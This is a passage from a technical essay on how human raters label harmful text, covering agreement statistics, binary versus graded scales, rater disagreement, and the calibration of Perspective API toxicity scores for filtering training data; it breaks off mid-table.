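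Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, also used prescriptive guidelines and trained raters, but on ordinary tweets. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day as hateful, offensive or neutral. Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. Only three people labelled each language, so these differences may reflect the individual raters as much as the languages.

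The kappa of 0.50 is also a poor measure of agreement on hate speech. Fleiss' kappa for three classes is an average of the kappas for each class against the other two, weighted by q(1 − q), where q is the class's share. Only about 0.3% of tweets in the random samples were hateful. If another 5% were offensive, the hateful class would have about 3% of the weight, so the 0.50 would mostly measure how well raters separate offensive tweets from neutral ones. The same study found an average kappa of 0.25 for scams across languages, although raw agreement was above 97%.

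Samples that cover the whole scale produce much higher agreement. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, had two people rate 300 web pages from 1, for pages that oppose a harmful activity, to 5, for pages that directly enable it. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.77 for these ratings and 0.83 for ratings of the pages' relevance. The pages came from a collection designed to include one page at each level for every harmful activity.

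Such a wide spread raises weighted kappa even when raters disagree just as often. Suppose two raters differ by one level on 40% of documents and agree on the rest. If the documents are spread evenly over levels 1 to 5, the average squared difference is 0.4, compared with 4 expected by chance, so quadratic weighted kappa is 0.90. If they are spread evenly over levels 2 to 4, the difference expected by chance is only 1.33 and kappa is 0.70. Unweighted kappa would be 0.50 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. Raters can therefore reach a weighted kappa near 0.8 on a balanced sample and still disagree often about the middle levels.

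### What cutting a scale loses

A yes-or-no label treats all the documents on one side of the cut as equal. For a normally distributed scale, we can calculate how much information this throws away. Let X be the graded value of a document, standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the label be 1 if X is above a cut t and 0 otherwise. The correlation between X and the label has two ingredients:

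- The covariance of X and the label is the average of X times the label, which for a normal variable equals φ(t), the height of the normal curve at the cut.
- The standard deviation of the label is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of documents above the cut.

Since X has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is

r = φ(t) / √(p(1 − p))

With the cut at the median, the correlation between X and the binary label is 0.399 / 0.5, or 0.80. With 10% of documents above the cut it is 0.1755 / 0.3, or 0.58, and with 1% it is 0.0267 / 0.0995, or 0.27. Anything linearly related to X loses the same proportion of its correlation. If a classifier's score correlates at 0.60 with the graded ratings, it will correlate at 0.48, 0.35 and 0.16 with the binary labels from these three cuts, although the classifier is no worse.

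The loss is largest for rare harms because the label only separates the top 1% of documents from the rest, so a recipe and a document just below the cut get the same label. Detecting a weak correlation with the label takes about 1/r² times as many documents as detecting it with the graded value, where r is the correlation between the label and the graded value. That is 1.6 times as many for a cut at the median and 14 times as many for a cut at 1%.

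More raters can make up for part of the loss. The last column below shows how many yes-or-no answers must be averaged to match the reliability of three averaged graded ratings. These numbers come from the Spearman-Brown formula, assuming graded ratings have a single-rater reliability of 0.68.

| Documents above the cut | Correlation that remains | Kappa for single answers | Yes-or-no answers equal to three graded ratings |
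|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 20 |

A scale with a few levels avoids most of this loss. If documents are split evenly across five levels, the level correlates at 0.94 with the underlying value.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for many real collections. Harm in web text isn't normally distributed, because most documents contain none. If a collection consisted only of recipes and death threats, a cut between them would lose almost nothing. The calculation is more relevant to documents near a threshold, where harm varies by degrees. Chatbot responses are an example, since chatbots often comply only partly with a harmful request. Nawal and colleagues rated such responses from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and argue that a binary label would hide this gradual erosion. With a cut at 3, for instance, a shift from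 1 to 2 wouldn't change the label.

The loss also matters less if the developer already knows the threshold, because raters' answers to a clear question about it are the labels the filter needs.

### The case for yes-or-no questions

The most obvious advantage of a yes-or-no question is speed. According to the table, seven yes-or-no answers are worth roughly three graded ratings for a cut at the median, so the yes-or-no question saves rater time only if raters answer it at least 2.3 times as fast. They would have to answer it 3.3 times as fast for a cut at 10%, and nearly seven times as fast for a cut at 1%. A very simple question about a short comment might be 2.3 times as fast, but I would not expect it to be seven times as fast, since raters must read the document in either case.

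A better argument for yes-or-no questions is that their rules are easier to make clear. A yes-or-no question has one boundary, while a five-level scale has four, and each boundary needs a definition and examples. A team that spends several rounds of testing on one boundary, as *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* did, may not have the money to do the same for four. Without that work, each rater will interpret "moderately harmful" in their own way.

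Raters also use scales differently. Suppose one rater gives five documents the ratings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives the same documents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They rank the documents identically but agree on none of the ratings, and at a threshold of 3 the first would remove two documents and the second three. Some people avoid the ends of a scale, and others rarely use the middle. A yes-or-no question does not remove such differences, because a harsh rater will still say yes more often, but it at least prevents unsure raters from choosing a middle rating.

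The middle category is a particular problem when it mixes severity with uncertainty. For *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 1,600 tweets "Yes", "Unsure" or "No" for hate speech, and counted "Unsure" as 0.5 when they calculated interval alpha. Alpha was 0.54 for English, 0.65 for Greek and 0.74 for French. Counting "Unsure" as 0.5 assumes it lies halfway between "Yes" and "No", but like "hard to say" in Civil Comments, it can express doubt as well as mild harm.

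The "Unsure" answers were useful because they helped Liartis and colleagues measure how much the share of hateful tweets depends on how borderline tweets are counted. A tweet was borderline if it had at least one "Unsure" or if raters disagreed about it. In English, 27% of tweets are hateful if all borderline tweets count as harmless, and 64% if they all count as hateful. A forced yes-or-no answer would have hidden some of the raters' doubts. The sensible compromise is to ask separately how harmful a text is and how sure the rater is, although this adds a second question.

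### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling avoids differences in how raters use a scale by asking them to compare texts with each other. A rater sees a small set, usually four texts, and picks the most harmful and the least harmful. If the rater picks A as the most harmful and D as the least, those two choices give five of the six possible comparisons. A is more harmful than B, C and D, and B and C are both more harmful than D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown.

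Each text appears in several sets, and its score is

(times chosen as most harmful − times chosen as least harmful) / times shown

If a text appears in eight sets and raters pick it as most harmful five times and least harmful once, it scores (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. A harsh rater and a lenient one can make the same choices, so their general severity doesn't affect the score, and nobody has to decide what "moderately harmful" means.

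Ruddit, a 2021 dataset of English Reddit comments, applies this method to offensiveness, with scores from −1 for the most supportive comments to 1 for the most offensive. The Ruddit paper describes the scores as highly reliable based on split-half reliability, which is measured by randomly dividing the raters' choices into two halves, calculating a full set of scores from each, and correlating the two sets. Like the reliability of any average, this figure will look much better than a kappa between two individual raters. It also measures whether the ordering repeats, which is an easier test than whether raters agree that a particular text is harmful enough to remove.

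The main limitation for filtering is that the scores are relative to the other texts in the collection, so a mild insult could score near 1 among recipes and near −1 among death threats. The method does not mark the point at which harm begins. A developer can fix this by asking a yes-or-no policy question about a sample of texts at different scores and seeing where the answers change, or by placing the same reference texts in every collection.

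### Rasch modelling

Rasch modelling keeps ordinary questions but corrects the answers statistically. The model, which comes from educational testing, treats a text somewhat like a student and each question like an exam item that may be easy or hard to "pass". A version for several raters also estimates how strict each rater is. For a yes-or-no question, it assumes that

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ − α

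P is the probability that the rater says yes, and θ is the harmfulness of the text. The difficulty δ is high for questions where only extreme texts get a yes, and α is high for raters who rarely say yes. This α is unrelated to Krippendorff's α. For graded answers, the model adds a term for each step between neighbouring levels, so the steps can differ in size.

Suppose a text with θ = 1 is rated on two questions, "Is it disrespectful?" with δ = −1 and "Does it call for killing?" with δ = 3. An average rater, with α = 0, has a 0.88 probability of saying yes to the first and 0.12 to the second. For a reluctant rater with α = 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.05. The model estimates all the values together from many texts, questions and raters, so a "no" from the reluctant rater lowers a text's score less than a "no" from the average one. This works only if the sets of texts that raters label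 overlap. If two groups of raters have no texts in common, the model cannot separate a difference in harshness between the groups from a difference in the texts they received.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2020, contains comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Raters answer ten questions about each comment, on topics such as disrespect, insult, dehumanisation and violence, and a statistical model combines the answers into one continuous score. The model also identifies raters whose answers do not fit the general pattern, for example because they click at random.

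Rasch reliability is the share of the variance in the estimated scores that is not estimation error. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.8, reliability is 1 − 0.8 / 4, or 0.80. It rises with the number of questions and raters per text, and its calculation assumes that the Rasch model is correct, so it is not comparable with kappa or with a split-half correlation.

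The model also gives each rater a single level of strictness, so it can't represent someone who is strict about sexual language but relaxed about political abuse. If raters disagree because they care about different things, correcting for overall strictness will not remove the disagreement. The model also places all harm on one scale, which is reasonable for hate speech but less so for a filter that covers both insults and instructions for culturing pathogens. A developer building such a filter would do better to score each kind of harm separately.

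For any one kind of harm, a team can avoid choosing between the two formats by asking several yes-or-no questions and combining the answers into a graded score. The team could ask whether a document names a dangerous pathogen, whether it describes a method, and whether the method is complete enough to follow. Each question can have a clear rule.

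## How raters disagree on intermediate cases

Even when the questions are clear, raters disagree about some texts, most of them near the middle of the scale. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) took 80 comments from each tenth of Perspective API's score range and had five people rate each comment. Agreement was 90% for comments scoring below 0.1 and 80% for those above 0.9, but only about 65% for those scoring 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.7 to 0.8.

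Severity ratings show a similar pattern. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote chatbot prompts at eleven intended levels of harm, from 0.0 to 1.0. A hundred people in the United States rated 150 of these prompts from 0 to 100. Their ratings varied most for prompts with intended levels of 0.4 to 0.8, such as a question about which objects the academic literature on self-harm mentions most often. The limits of the scale explain part of this pattern, because ratings that average near 0 or 100 cannot vary much.

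### The AIMS study

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) built the AIMS dataset entirely from texts with intermediate classifier scores. The texts are chatbot prompts, not web documents, but a filter's doubtful cases also have intermediate scores.

The prompts come from WildGuardMix, a public dataset with binary harm labels. Ferrao and colleagues trained three copies of a classifier on a tenth of it, averaged their harm probabilities for each remaining prompt, and selected from the prompts whose average fell between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of the selected prompts are adversarial, meaning they disguise their purpose, for example as fiction.

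Six university students labelled about 320 prompts each. For each one, they wrote a sentence on what the user wanted and chose one of four harm labels: "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful". The team discarded unusable labels, which left 1,724 labels on 1,275 prompts. Two or more students had labelled 225 of the prompts, which gives 945 pairs of labels to compare.

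Both students chose "completely harmful" for 23.9% of the pairs and "completely safe" for 15.6%, so they agreed on one of the two extremes for 39.5% of the pairs. After the team merged the four labels into safe and harmful, Cohen's kappa was 0.55.

The new binary labels contradicted the original ones for 27.5% of prompts. For 15.2% of all prompts, the students chose "harmful" where the WildGuardMix label was "safe", and for 12.3% they chose "safe" where it was "harmful". Ferrao and colleagues then trained a classifier twice on the same prompts, changing only the labels. Its average F1, a score that combines precision with the share of harmful texts caught, was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the new ones.

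The 0.011 improvement in F1 may be real, but it is small. For another classifier in the same study, the 95% interval extends about 0.012 either side of its F1, and ten runs of a different training method had a standard deviation of 0.010. Repeating the training a few times with each set of labels would show whether the improvement is more than chance.

If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that two students disagreed on the binary label in about 22% of pairs. That is close to the 27.5% rate at which the students contradicted WildGuardMix, so much of the relabelling could be ordinary variation between raters rather than the correction of errors.

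### Does mostly adjacent disagreement support a binary label?

Ferrao and colleagues describe rater disagreements as typically between "adjacent categories rather than across the safe/harmful boundary", and conclude that merging the four labels into two is reasonable.

However, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are adjacent levels on opposite sides of the boundary between safe and harmful. About 22% of pairs crossed that boundary, and at most 60.5% of pairs disagreed at all, so at least about a third of the disagreements were about whether the prompt was harmful. Adjacent disagreement is better evidence that the students ordered the prompts similarly, which is a reason to keep the four levels rather than merge them.

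The four levels also measure raters' confidence more than severity. One example in AIMS asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back. The rater labeled it "completely harmful", presumably because they were sure that insults count as harmful rather than because they thought this one was severe. A developer could use these labels to find doubtful prompts, but not to set a severity threshold.

Selecting a narrow band of prompts lowers kappa by itself, so the kappa of 0.55 is not evidence of careless rating. For example, in a collection with equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts, a tenth of them in the uncertain band, raters might agree on 98% of prompts outside the band and 78% inside it. Kappa would then be 0.56 for the band and 0.92 for the whole collection.

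*WildGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced WildGuardMix, also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 for the harmfulness of its test prompts, although that set is not limited to an uncertain band. Either the AIMS students were more consistent than the earlier raters, or the AIMS prompts were not much harder for people to rate. The 39.5% agreement on the extremes favours the second explanation, because it suggests that many prompts that confused the classifier were clear to two students.

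The 945 pairs are less evidence than they seem, because a minority of prompts supplied most of them. The 225 prompts have 674 labels, or about three each. Three raters form three pairs, so an even spread would have given about 675 pairs. But six raters form 15 pairs, and two form only one. If no prompt had more than six raters, the published totals imply that at most 65 prompts had five or six, and that these supplied at least 600 of the 945 pairs.

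Some of these may be pilot prompts. All six students labelled the same 30 prompts before the main work, and the team then finalised its guidelines. Those prompts could supply 450 pairs. Ferrao and colleagues do not say whether they counted these pairs, but if they did, nearly half of all the pairs predate the final guidelines. Giving every prompt equal weight would be fairer.

The other 1,050 prompts have only one label each. The team also split the score band into six ranges and gave one to each student, so a strict student would make a whole range look more harmful than the ranges next to it.

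### What a small panel does to a divided opinion

More labels per prompt would help, and the binomial distribution shows by how much. If a share p of some population would call a text toxic, and a developer picks n raters from it at random, the probability of exactly k toxic votes is

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 40% of people would call a text toxic, four raters will give it zero, one, two, three or four toxic votes with probabilities 0.13, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.03, respectively. Two votes are enough under the at-least-half rule of Civil Comments, so the text gets a toxic majority label 52% of the time, although most people would not call it toxic. With fifteen raters, the figure falls to 21%.

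| Share of people who would call the text toxic | Labelled toxic by 4 raters | By 5 raters | By 15 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 52% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 69% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 82% | 68% | 79% |
| 80% | 97% | 94% | 99.6% |

The high figures for four raters come partly from ties, which count as toxic. If the label required three votes out of four, a text that 40% of people call toxic would get it 18% of the time instead of 52%, but a text that 60% call toxic would get it only 48% of the time. Using an odd number of raters avoids ties.

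The vote share itself has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If 40% of all raters would label a text toxic, the standard error of the share observed in a sample is 0.24 with four raters, 0.13 with fifteen and 0.05 with a hundred, so halving the error takes four times as many raters. When two of four raters label a comment toxic, the 95% interval for the share of all raters who would do so is about 0.15 to 0.85 by Wilson's method. With 50 votes out of 100, the interval is 0.40 to 0.60.

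The number of raters a text needs depends on how close it is to the threshold. A developer needs about 92 raters to separate a true share of 40% from 50% by 1.96 standard errors, but only seven if the true share is 20%. It makes sense to start with a few raters per text and add more only where the vote is close.

Researchers usually settle for far fewer than 92. Kumar and colleagues chose five ratings per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. The running vote share came within 10% of the final share by the second rating for 37% of comments and by the fifth for 78%. These figures overstate how well five ratings work, because the final share includes those same five ratings and ten raters is a small panel.

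Other studies recommend more raters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) studied how far ratings split into opposing camps and found that its estimates improved little beyond about 20 raters per text. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that at least 25 raters per item were needed to compare two models by their average error on 1,000 items. Neither figure is a rule for how many raters a majority label needs, but both are well above the three to five that most datasets have.

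### Four sources of disagreement

The binomial calculation treats a split vote as a fact about the population and does not explain why raters differ. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by failures to carry out the task, ambiguous policies and differences in values. Missing context is another common cause.

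| Source | Typical sign | Does a larger panel help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | A rater changes the answer on a second reading | Yes | More raters and attention checks |
| Vague guidelines | Raters apply different rules to the same kind of text | It measures the split but does not settle it | A rule for that kind of text |
| Missing context | Answers change when raters see the surrounding text | No | Show the context |
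| Stable differences between people | Each rater repeats the same answer, but the answers differ | It measures the split but does not settle it | A decision about whose judgement counts |

#### Slips

Majority voting handles disagreement best when it comes from slips. If each rater misjudges a clearly harmful text 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, a majority of three raters is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time.

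*Hatemoji* (2021) interviewed its raters to find out how common labelling slips were. Three trained people had labelled 3,930 test cases of emoji-based hate, and the paper reviewed the 289 that they disagreed about or flagged as unrealistic. It replaced 119 of these as ambiguous or unrealistic. The other 170 (59%) were presumably mostly slips. But these test cases had intended answers, and slips probably explain much less of the disagreement over borderline web text.

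Majority voting is harder to rely on when many raters share the same misunderstanding. Oesterling and colleagues studied DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. Raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some also marked a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful and the chatbot had replied safely.

#### Vague guidelines

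For each DICES rater, Oesterling and colleagues trained a simple model that predicts the rater's labels from rules, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject". They then looked for rules in these models that were missing from a similar model of the experts' labels. Some raters considered it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

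The method finds where raters differ from the experts, but people still have to decide whether a difference comes from a mistake, a gap in the policy or a reasonable objection. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that policy gaps and reasonable objections overlap, because closing a gap often means choosing between values.

Training can increase agreement between raters without showing that their labels are correct. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of raters labelled posts separately and then discussed their disagreements with a trainer. Average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. Some of this increase may have come from easier batches or a change in how many posts were hateful. Even if all of it came from the discussions, a new pair with a different trainer might settle on different rules.

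#### Missing context

For *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021) had new raters label 10,000 texts from Civil Comments. The new raters saw the previous comment, which the original raters had not seen. They give the example of "Keep the hell out", which looks rude without the previous comment, a question about the title of a film.

The vote share fell for 24.2% of comments and rose for 9.6%. For one reply, which asked whether all Chinese people looked alike to the previous writer, it fell from 70% to 0% once raters saw the hostile comment it was answering. The binary label changed for only about 5% of comments.

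The change in vote shares overstates the effect of context, because different people gave the two sets of ratings. Xenos and colleagues describe the original panels as having ten raters, while their own had five. A comment that 10% of people find toxic would get different vote shares from two such panels about 73% of the time even if context made no difference.

The 5% of labels that changed amounts to about 530 comments. That is a large number relative to the toxic comments in the sample, of which there were only about 800 if the rate was 8%, as in Civil Comments as a whole. Most labels stayed the same because most comments were plainly harmless. Sampling error must account for some of the 530 changes, but a developer who filters forum threads comment by comment should at least test whether showing raters the thread changes their labels. Adding raters who see only the isolated comment would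 just give a more precise estimate of how it looks in isolation.

#### Stable differences between people

In their main study, Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five raters for each of 107,620 comments. Raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments. All five raters agreed on only 28% of the comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic".

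The study estimated how a rater's background changes the odds of calling a comment at least "moderately toxic". Odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. The last column below applies each estimate to a comment that a person in the comparison group would call toxic 40% of the time.

| Rater | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a toxic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
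| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 55% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 52% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 50% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 47% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 34% |

Gender made no significant difference. The estimates for personal experience are less certain than the others because people answered those questions after rating the comments, and the rating may have influenced what they remembered or counted as toxic.

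The difference between a 40% and a 52% chance that a rater labels the comment toxic is modest, but it can decide a majority label. A panel of fifteen people who are not LGBTQ+ would label the comment toxic 21% of the time, and a panel of fifteen LGBTQ+ people 57% of the time. With 101 people in each panel, the figures would be about 2% and 68%. Larger panels reduce chance variation but not the difference between the groups, so the two larger panels would disagree with each other more often than the two smaller ones.

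Demographic groups explain only a small part of why individuals differ. In *PluriHarms*, demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* compared LGBTQ raters, African American raters and a control group on Civil Comments. Agreement between raters from different groups was 80% to 84% of the level predicted from agreement within each group. Agreement within groups was also low, with alphas between 0.20 and 0.27, so most of the disagreement was between members of the same group.

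There is better evidence that individuals differ in stable ways. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, 100 of a person's ratings and had it predict their ratings of other prompts. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points out of 100, compared with 25.4 when it had only the group's average ratings. Random errors in a person's ratings would not help predict their other ratings. However, some of the improvement may come from learning that a person habitually gives high or low numbers, which is weak evidence about their values.

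Expert raters also disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on whether chatbot replies were therapeutically appropriate, and attributed this to differences in their professional frameworks rather than demographics.

The effect of raters' identity also varies with the material they rate. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that ethnicity and gender consistently contribute to divided ratings, but their estimate for African American raters is negative in one DICES dataset and positive in the other. They also found that ratings of some comments with five or six raters remained divided however they grouped the raters. With so few raters, it is often impossible to tell which group, if any, is behind a disagreement.

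Demographic effects can be clearer for a particular kind of harm, such as bias. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, simulated panels with different demographics. South Asian, Latino and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 examples of bias that other groups marked safe. As with coded slurs, the raters in the minority may be better informed.

A graded scale does not avoid the problem, because groups can also use its levels differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared 0-to-4 ratings of the same kind of images with the verdicts of trained raters who followed written guidelines. Latino and East Asian groups separated violations of the guidelines from acceptable images about as well as other groups, but a higher rating from them was a less reliable sign of a violation. A threshold of 3 may therefore be stricter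 for one group's ratings than for another's.

A developer who filters by vote share has to choose which population the share describes and recruit raters from it. To also catch harm that only a minority recognises, the developer can remove any text that a majority of at least one group calls harmful. Oesterling and colleagues similarly suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to a model of the majority's labels. Such rules can only increase the number of texts removed. The extra removals seem acceptable for catching coded slurs, but less so for political or religious arguments, where each group may object to different texts and the filter would remove them all.

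## What a classifier's score means and how to calibrate it

A filter's threshold usually applies to a classifier score rather than a vote share, and what that score means depends on how the classifier's developers produced it.

The best-documented example is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Publishers such as The New York Times use it to moderate comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that 29 used it to filter training data for language models.

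### Jigsaw's accounts of its score

Jigsaw and Google have described the score in two ways. The first treats it as a prediction of the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) quotes Jigsaw's documentation, which defines a score as "how likely it is that a reader would perceive the comment" as toxic. A GitHub user quotes what appears to be a longer version, in which "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic.

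Google's technical specification for the service instead describes the score as a "level of confidence" in the label. Lucy Vasserman, a Jigsaw engineer, similarly explained in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* that very high and very low scores mean high confidence, and mid-range scores mean low confidence.

The two accounts differ most on intermediate scores. Under the first, a score of 0.5 means that readers disagree about whether the text is harmful. Under the second, it means that the classifier is uncertain which label is correct. A human reviewer could resolve that uncertainty, but not a disagreement among readers.

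Rieder and Skop's description of the training data supports reading the score as confidence that a comment is toxic. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale, and Jigsaw merged their answers into a single label. If that label was binary, the model learned how often similar comments are labelled toxic, not what share of people object to them.

On neither account does the score measure severity, as Rieder and Skop point out, so a mild insult can score 0.9.

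The training labels also cover more comments than the published definition of toxicity does. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues note that the raters' instructions required only one of these two conditions, so raters could label a rude comment toxic even if it would drive nobody away. Scores are therefore probably higher than the published definition would justify.

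### From a half-toxic dataset to a real collection

Hartmann and colleagues also object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Real collections contain far fewer toxic texts. A score that is an accurate probability on that dataset will therefore be too high on most others.

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments, and that 100 comments score about 0.9, of which 90 are toxic. The classifier gave this score to 9% of the toxic comments and 1% of the harmless ones. A developer then applies it to 100,000 documents, of which 1% are toxic. At the same rates, it gives this score to 90 of the 1,000 toxic documents and 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 90 of these 1,080 documents, or about 8%, are toxic.

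The general formula uses odds:

odds of toxicity = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Here s is the score from the half-toxic dataset and π is the prevalence in the new collection. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. At a prevalence of 7.6%, close to that of Civil Comments, the odds become 9 × 0.082 = 0.74, or a probability of 43%.

| Score on the half-toxic dataset | Probability at 7.6% prevalence | Probability at 1% prevalence |
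|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 50% |

At 1% prevalence, a document needs a score of 0.99 to be as likely toxic as harmless.

This correction assumes that the score is accurate on the half-toxic dataset, that toxicity means the same thing in both collections, and that the developer knows the new prevalence. It also assumes that toxic documents in the new collection have the same distribution of scores as toxic comments in the old one, and that the same holds for harmless documents and comments. This last assumption is doubtful for web text, because harmless web documents include source code and safety data sheets, which look nothing like harmless comments on a news site.

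*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) provides a rough check of Perspective's scores against human judgments. The study sampled 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 UK general election, 50 from each 0.05 step of Perspective's range, and had five trained people label each one. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that the majority would call the tweet toxic.

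For the formula to turn 0.7 into 0.2, about 10% of all the tweets would have to be toxic. The true share was probably much lower. Even the harshest rater called only 103 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, and high-scoring tweets were almost certainly more common in this sample than in the full collection. The formula would have correctly lowered the score, but by too much. A developer who can label a sample of the target collection should rely on those labels instead of the formula.

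### Long documents and other languages

Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation doesn't mention this limit. Most comments fit within it, but it covers only the first 80 or 90 words of a web page, so a page with a harmless opening would pass the filter even if the rest were harmful.

A developer can split each page into pieces and use the highest piece score as the page's score, but this makes long pages more likely to exceed the threshold. If each piece of harmless text has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, and the pieces are independent, a harmless page of 20 pieces has an 18% chance of removal. The developer would have to calibrate the page's highest score separately from the scores of individual pieces.

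The scores also differ between languages. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and found a median of 0.132, which fell to 0.012 after machine translation into English. Translation hardly changed the scores of Italian tweets on the same subject, although it may soften insults. On average, a moderator using fixed thresholds would have removed four times as many tweets in German as in translation.

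In a separate sample of tweets from German-speaking countries, just ten values made up more than 10% of the scores. Nogara and colleagues suspect a fault in the model, because scores in other countries followed a smooth curve. A developer who calibrates on English and applies the same threshold to German would probably remove too much German text. Removing a fixed percentage of each language, as *Apertus* does, avoids comparing scores across languages but assumes each language has the same share of toxic text.

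### Retraining and closure

Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose a version, so the same text could get different scores in different years. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured the change on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web sentences split into prompts and continuations for testing language models. They rescored the prompts in February 2023 and compared the results with the original scores, which date from before September 2020. At a threshold of 0.5, about 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way. They report a 49% net reduction in toxic prompts, although their counts of 21,744 before and 11,676 after give 46%.

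According to Vidgen and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores partly so that 0.8 would remain a useful threshold after each update. But the number of complete sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell from about 25,000 to 5,228. A developer who kept a threshold near 0.8 would have removed far fewer of these sentences in 2023 than in 2020.

The dataset probably exaggerates the change. It contains equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the old model's scale, selected by their old scores, although high-scoring sentences are rare on the web. The top quarter would therefore include many sentences that the old model scored too high by chance, and almost any new model would give them lower scores. The new scores may also be more accurate. But a developer comparing an old filter with a new one still has to rescore both sets of texts.

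Retraining also affected comparisons between language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, and 24 of them changed places in the ranking by share of toxic outputs, where first place is the least toxic. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

Rescoring with Perspective will soon be impossible. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service remains active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive contains record identifiers and scores, but researchers must get the texts from the original datasets. Where those datasets include human labels, researchers can still study what the scores meant, but they cannot use the archive to score new documents.

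Developers who filter with Perspective will need another classifier. They will also need a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models that developers can download and keep at a fixed version. Fixing the version prevents unannounced retraining but doesn't make the scores accurate. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public competition data, so its definition of toxicity is much the same as Perspective's.

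### Checking a score against labels

A developer can check any classifier's calibration by grouping a labelled sample of documents by score, then comparing each group's average score with the share that people labelled harmful. The table below shows this comparison for an invented sample of 1,000 documents.

| Score range | Documents | Average score | Share labelled harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
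| 0 to 0.2 | 700 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 120 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
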